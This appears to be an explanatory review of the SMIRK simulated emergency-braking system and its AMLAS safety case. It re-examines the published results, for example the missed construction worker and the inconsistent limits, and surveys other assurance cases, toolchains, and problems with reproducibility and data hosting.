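*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, by Markus Borg and colleagues, describes SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for a simulated car, and its complete AMLAS safety case. The team, from the Swedish research institute RISE, Lund University and four companies, believes this is the first complete, peer-reviewed application of AMLAS by anyone other than its inventors.

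The SMIRK team invited the developers of AMLAS to give a workshop and adapted most of SMIRK's requirements from an earlier pedestrian-crossing study with York authors. SMIRK is therefore good evidence that a well-connected outside team can use AMLAS, but weaker evidence that a company with only the guidance document could.

The team kept the operational design domain very small so they could finish the case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. The pedestrian must be upright, so SMIRK isn't designed to detect someone lying on the road.

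SMIRK decides whether to brake in four steps:

1. A radar tracks objects ahead. If the car would hit one within 4 seconds, SMIRK examines the latest camera image. At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in that time.
2. A YOLO network looks for a pedestrian in the image.
3. If it finds one, a "safety cage" checks whether the detection is believable. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild pictures, tries to rebuild that part of the image and rejects it if the error is too large. A few hand-written rules also apply, for example that pedestrians don't fly.
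4. If the detection passes, SMIRK applies the brakes at full power.

The safety cage is meant to prevent "ghost braking", hard braking for something that isn't a person, such as a traffic cone. The team rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but a driver who sees the pedestrian can still brake, whereas the driver has no chance to counteract an unexpected emergency stop.

### Eight people and five shapes

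All the images come from ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. The team scripted 4,928 scenarios using the eight human figures they had selected from the simulator's catalogue, and another 100 using simple shapes. They divided the figures between the three data sets that AMLAS requires, so that no figure appears in more than one:

| Data set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, businessman | Cylinder |
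| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Businesswoman, boy, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This is much better than dividing the images at random, which would have put nearly identical frames of the same person in all three sets. But the verification set's 208,884 images show only three people, so they are weak evidence of how SMIRK would respond to other people.

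The main performance requirement is that SMIRK identifies pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 metres. The team took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that SMIRK could achieve it. Meeting the target shows that it is feasible, but not why 93% is safe enough. Published examples can easily become standards this way, because a team under pressure will find it easier to copy a number than to derive one.

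Before testing, the partners formally inspected the requirements and the data specification. Each reviewer studied the document alone before the group met to compare findings. After inspecting the requirements, the partners added two more, that SMIRK should identify pedestrians regardless of their size and regardless of their appearance.

### The published results

Engineers from one of the companies, Infotiv, led the verification and took no part in developing the model. These are their main results:

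| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per 100 images within 80 metres | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentages in the first two rows don't add up to 100, partly because the team divided by all the images in range, including those without a pedestrian. The detector alone produced too many false positives, so SMIRK needs the safety cage to meet its requirements.

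The team then ran the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape, and repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and never for a shape. In the original 25 pedestrian scenarios, the car still hit two pedestrians, both of whom had started 20 metres away or less.

Borg and colleagues conclude that all the requirements are met and that their evidence is sufficient to show the learned component is safe in its operational design domain. A reader can test that conclusion using only the published tables.

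### The missed construction worker

The safety cage reduced false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it increased the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Most of the increase at close range came from the construction worker, whom SMIRK missed in 54 images without the cage and 2,600 with it. Misses of the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. Borg and colleagues pay most attention to the boy because the detector often misses him at long range, but those misses are beyond the 80 metres that SMIRK has to cover.

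All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. The three pedestrian figures appeared in the same scenarios, so each should account for about 29,000 of the 87,012 pedestrian images in that range. That gives a miss rate of about 9% for the worker and about 1% for the boy. The average of 3.2% is below the 7% limit even though the worker's rate exceeds it.

This is probably because the autoencoder learned from three people in ordinary clothes and treats a man in work clothes as an anomaly. SMIRK's safety cage is also designed to keep rejecting an object once it has rejected it, whatever later frames contain, so a single bad frame could prevent the car from braking for the worker at all.

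SMIRK did brake for him in all eight system tests in which he appeared. But a system that failed to brake in 9% of encounters would still pass eight independent tests about 47% of the time. An assessor could reasonably decide that SMIRK doesn't meet the requirement to identify people regardless of their appearance, which the reviewers had added to address this kind of problem.

The team could try to fix this by adding the worker to the training data, but could then no longer use him as an unseen test. All eight figures are already in use, so a fresh verification set would require a new figure.

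### Three more things a reader can check

As written, the requirement on consecutive frames allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the results table allows 3%. SMIRK's 2.3% meets only the table's limit. The result also shows that the misses cluster, because independent misses at the same overall rate would put two or more in only about 0.4% of sequences. The team keeps its documents under version control in the public repository, so the history may show which limit is the mistake.

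The 25 pedestrian scenarios are also meant to cover every pair of test conditions, but they can't, because six pedestrian types and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs. One missing pair is the construction worker walking straight towards the car.

Third, in one scenario a pedestrian runs towards the car from 20 metres away while the car travels at 16 metres per second. SMIRK brakes, but the car hits the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second, although it had about a second to slow down. In the other collision, the car slowed from 11 to 3.11 metres per second within 15 metres. Braking that hard for one second would reduce its speed by about 4 metres per second. The radar may have reported the runner late. The published delay is zero, but the team measured it from the moment the radar reported a danger, so it wouldn't include a late report.

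SMIRK is still a useful example, since most developers publish too little for outsiders to find such mistakes. The problems also show that reproducing the evidence doesn't guarantee reaching the same judgement. An engineer who looked only at the averages could rerun every test, get the same 2,600 misses and still overlook the worker.

### What the team found difficult

Borg and colleagues had difficulty with AMLAS because it gives high-level guidance and leaves many detailed decisions to the team. They don't report needing a stage that it lacked. Their finished case was large, even though the road it covered was almost empty.

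One such decision concerned negative examples, the images that teach a detector what isn't a pedestrian. Real roads have dogs, bins and road signs, but in the simulator every object had to be scripted, and only the clouds varied on their own. The team had to add pictures of cylinders before the detector could tell people from simple shapes. They leave open how to write data requirements for negative examples in a simulator.

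The team also had to decide what to show the autoencoder. Given the whole image, it could detect nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road barely changed the error because the background took up so much of the picture. The team then tried three ways of cropping the image around the detected object, and stretching the contents of the detector's box to a standard shape worked best. Even then the autoencoder was unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. A new team that wants to replace the safety cage needs this kind of information.

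The scoring confused people too. A detection counts as a false positive if its box overlaps the true one by less than half, even when it contains a pedestrian. In one case the true box was oddly large because a single pixel of the pedestrian was visible below an arm. The team recommends teaching everyone what the scores mean, and uses "false positive" only for the network and "ghost braking" for the car.

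The team also replaced YOLO's standard formula for ranking candidate models, which gives 90% of the weight to how precisely the boxes fit, with a single measure that accepts any box with at least 50% overlap. They chose this measure mainly because an assessor would find it easier to understand. It also suits the purpose, since the car should brake for a pedestrian even if the box is a little too wide.

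### Rerunning SMIRK today

The public repository contains the code, trained weights and test reports. AI Sweden, a non-profit organisation, hosts the 185 GB of images. RISE provides separate commands for generating data, training and evaluating the detector, training and evaluating the autoencoder, and testing the system in the simulator.

An outsider could therefore check the detector's results using the images, the weights and the team's published confidence threshold of 0.448. To repeat the braking tests or create a new pedestrian, they would also need the simulator, Pro-SiVIC.

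The software is getting old. The Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry *smirk* lists Python 3.7.9 and TensorFlow 2.3 among the repository's requirements, and Python 3.7 has had no security updates since June 2023. The repository includes a file that fixes the versions of 110 libraries, which makes it much more likely that the code can be made to run. Borg and colleagues say the repository also has instructions for reproducing the results, but its front page has only installation steps, basic commands and a note that more instructions will follow.

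### Who has used it

*SMIRK*, a separate article by Socha, Borg and Henriksson, offers the software for research on testing, requirements and verification. The safety-case paper suggests extending SMIRK's operational design domain, moving it to another simulator, and studying how to update its safety case as the system changes.

No outside team appears to have published a rerun of SMIRK or a changed version of its safety case, although a thesis or small workshop paper could easily escape notice. Yu and colleagues list SMIRK among driving systems that have safety cases, but their own work is on SimLingo. According to Ecosyste.ms, four people had copied the repository to their own accounts, 16 had bookmarked it, and nobody had changed the code for more than two years. These figures are only a rough guide to interest, because anyone can download the code without leaving a public trace.

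The best documented reuse connected with SMIRK is its team's own use of earlier work. The team took its requirements from the crossing study, and its architecture and 4-second threshold from PeVi, an earlier pedestrian detection system. They confirmed the threshold during a research visit to Luxembourg. Most teams that want to reuse a published system can't arrange a visit, so its developers should document where such numbers come from.

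Extending SMIRK to a real car would be a much bigger job than extending it within the simulator. RISE forbids using SMIRK in real vehicles. The safety case covers only the risks that machine learning introduces, and assumes that the rest of the development complies with ISO 26262. A carmaker would have to supply evidence of that compliance, provide real images, and replace most of the Python code.

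### Wildfires, sepsis and prostate cancer

Most other full or partial applications of AMLAS involved people who had helped to develop it. Paterson and colleagues report that Hawkins, the lead author of the AMLAS guidance, and others applied the whole method to a satellite-based wildfire alert system. They published a complete example of their argument, which concerned two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one. The example shows how the patterns look when filled in, but it can't show whether people new to the method could apply it without its developers.

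The AI Clinician is a medical system that uses reinforcement learning to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Researchers at Imperial College London built it as a proof of concept, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they still disagree about the right balance.

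Festor and colleagues applied AMLAS to this existing system in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). The team included Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli of York, who later co-wrote the AMLAS article. The first two stages were the hardest. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree which treatments would be unsafe, and how the software's advice might lead to them, before anyone could write the requirements. Even experts may not agree on the correct dose for a patient with sepsis, whereas a team can calculate the requirements for recognising a stop sign from the braking distance.

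Paterson and colleagues mention a second medical application of AMLAS, to software that helps diagnose prostate cancer and is in clinical trials and clinical use. Once the software was in operation, the team found a hazard that its original analysis had missed. The software could correctly report cancer in a sample but mark too little of the affected tissue. A test that counted only correct diagnoses would record this as a success. The team therefore went back to its hazard analysis, which comes before AMLAS begins.

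### Apollo and Quanser

Researchers at York University in Canada, which is not connected to the University of York in England, have built assurance cases for vehicles made by others. Yu and colleagues, from the same group, cite two examples. In 2025, Odu and colleagues studied how well language models could generate a safety case for the path-prediction component of Baidu's Apollo driving system. In 2024, Sivakumar and colleagues designed a case for a reinforcement-learning component in a vehicle made by Quanser, which supplies teaching and research laboratories.

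| Case | Who built it | What they reused | What was public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | Swedish team, with advice from York | AMLAS, earlier requirements and an earlier architecture | Code, images, weights, argument and results |
| Wildfire alert | Hawkins and others | AMLAS | The complete argument |
| AI Clinician | Authors including two from York | AMLAS and Imperial's system | A published case study |
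| Apollo | Canadian group | Baidu's system | Baidu's code and the case |
| Quanser | Canadian group | Quanser's vehicle | A published account of the case |

Apollo is a useful choice because Baidu has released its code, so other researchers can examine the same system. But the code doesn't show what Baidu's engineers knew about hazards, or how the vehicles performed in tests the company kept private. An outside team can therefore write a well-organised argument about such a system with very little evidence to support it.

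The Apollo case was used a second time when the Canadian group included it among the four cases in its trial of language models as reviewers. This counts as reuse of a published argument, though by people from the group that produced it. The trial needed only the text of the case, which suggests that publishing an argument can be worthwhile even when the team can't release the code or data.

### The ALC Toolchain in students' hands

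The uses of Vanderbilt's toolchain that come closest to outside use are student projects, and the people who made the toolchain supervised them.

Wang used the ALC Toolchain to model a self-driving car whose steering combines a neural network with a conventional image-processing controller, in fixed proportions (*Evaluation of ALC Toolchain on Neural Network models and Architectures*). Separately, he trained a network to recognise vehicles in Google Colab, an online programming notebook. It was right on 96.67% of test images, but Wang writes that the work in Colab lacked reproducibility and traceability, both of which he credits the toolchain with providing.

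Wang's view is plausible because he had tried both ways of working, but he used them for different tasks, and nobody else tried to repeat either project. A fair test would be to give a second student the records from each project and measure how long it took to recover the training data and reach the same accuracy. Wang planned to improve training and testing within the toolchain, so these presumably still needed work.

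In *Tools for Assured Autonomy*, Sigdel extended the toolchain by connecting it to ReSonAte, the risk-estimation tool, for a simulated underwater robot that has to avoid moving obstacles. His plugin extracts collisions and other events from a finished experiment's recording and passes them to ReSonAte. The project is a good sign that a newcomer can add a feature. But Sigdel lists the toolchain's complex design and network faults among his main difficulties, and he had its developers as mentors, while somebody at another university would have to solve the same problems from the documentation.

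### What a tutorial can teach

A tutorial is most useful in the first few days. It gives newcomers commands that should work and shows roughly what the correct output looks like, so they can tell a broken installation from a misunderstanding. With old research software, this can determine whether they continue. Tutorials also include details missing from papers, such as the order in which to start the programs.

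The instructions for SMIRK and the ALC Toolchain teach users how to operate the tools, but not how to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. A newcomer who follows SMIRK's instructions can evaluate a detector and get a table of scores, but nothing in the commands would prompt her to ask why one requirement has two limits, or whether the average hides a problem with one person. Similarly, a user could follow every step of the ALC Toolchain's walkthroughs correctly without learning how many runs a claim would need.

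A tutorial could teach some of this judgement through exercises with known answers, and SMIRK would suit such an exercise well. Students could have half an hour with the requirements and the verification tables to decide which requirements the system meets. Those who accept the averages will pass the system. The instructor can then ask them to calculate the miss rate for each person within 50 metres. This would need no software and would probably teach more about assurance than a day spent installing a simulator.

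### Simulators that disagree

An outsider who can't obtain the original simulator may have to use another one, and the results may not carry over. In earlier work by Borg and colleagues, very similar test scenarios gave considerably different results in two simulators. They therefore recommend moving SMIRK to other simulators as a research topic. If the results changed, researchers would have to find out whether the cause was the braking system, the images or the simulated physics.

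The radar is a likely source of differences. SMIRK's developers gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every shape a simple spherical one. Unrealistic radar echoes are harder to spot than unrealistic-looking people, because judging them takes a sensor expert. The developers acknowledge that more detailed signatures might have changed the system test results.

Newer versions of the same simulator can cause similar problems. For instance, a team that updates the old underwater simulator used in the ALC example should first repeat a few of the original runs in both versions. Otherwise it can't tell the effects of its own changes from the effects of the simulator update.

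### Links and data that disappear

Keeping data available is also hard, as SMIRK shows. GitHub hosts the code but recommends keeping repositories below 5 GB, and the data set contains 185 GB of images. None of the project's partners volunteered to store the images indefinitely, and AI Sweden agreed only after long negotiations. Even so, the paper gives two different web addresses for the data set, and if AI Sweden reorganises its website, a reader may have to write to the authors. A permanent identifier and a hash of the files would be safer.

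The SimLingo case has a similar weakness. Yu and colleagues say their complete hazard analysis is on GitHub, but the link goes to a service that hides authors' names during peer review, and such links are often temporary. Without the hazard analysis, a reader can see the top level of the argument but can't check which dangerous instructions the team considered.

Maintenance is a problem for similar reasons. After a research grant ends, the software often depends on one enthusiastic person. The SMIRK team tried to avoid this by making a named unit at RISE responsible for the code and fitting the project into the institute's long-term plans. Borg and colleagues wrote that time would tell whether this was enough. The lack of recent changes suggests it wasn't enough to keep the software up to date, though the code and its history remain public.

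### What companies won't publish

By using synthetic images, the SMIRK team avoided having to publish recordings of real people or a carmaker's private test data, but they still ran into legal problems. The companies involved were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might make them liable, and Borg and colleagues warn that legal discussions can stop a research project. As a compromise, the team largely removed the records of which partner had contributed what. They accept that this weakens their work, because an assessor may be unable to find out whether the same person wrote and approved a document.

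A more basic problem is that confidential training data still prevent outsiders from checking how Boeing's original TaxiNet would have performed in the published tests. Boeing at first withheld the training details, and the published failure rates describe a copy that Berkeley's researchers later trained themselves.

A company that can't release its recordings could at least publish detailed counts. Readers can calculate the miss rate for the construction worker from a few rows of figures, without seeing an image. A carmaker could publish similar tables by distance, lighting and type of clothing without identifying anyone. It might worry that competitors or lawyers would use them, but outside readers would learn much more from these tables than from an average accuracy or a statement that all tests passed.

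### Sharing evidence as well as code

A newer project is meant to make reuse normal practice. *Open Source Safety Consortium*, a robotics forum post by one of the project's founders, proposes publishing hazard analyses, safety requirements, tests, assumptions and known gaps with open-source components, and updating them alongside the code. Polymath Robotics is a founding member. The first example is a protective stop, a device that halts a machine when there is danger, with its firmware, hardware design and a draft safety case. The device isn't certified yet.

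A protective stop is a sensible place to start because it does much the same job on many machines. Evidence about it should be easier to reuse than evidence about a learned component, which depends heavily on what the camera sees in each place. The founder accepts that a haul truck would still need its own braking argument and its own tests at the mine.

An open question in the post is how much of the evidence another developer could reuse, and whether this would save more work than it takes to adapt and maintain it. SMIRK could help answer this for a learned component with little work. A team unconnected to SMIRK could add one new pedestrian, repair the safety cage so that it accepts the construction worker, and update the case. Recording the hours spent and every document replaced would give other developers a first measurement of how useful an open safety case is to them.
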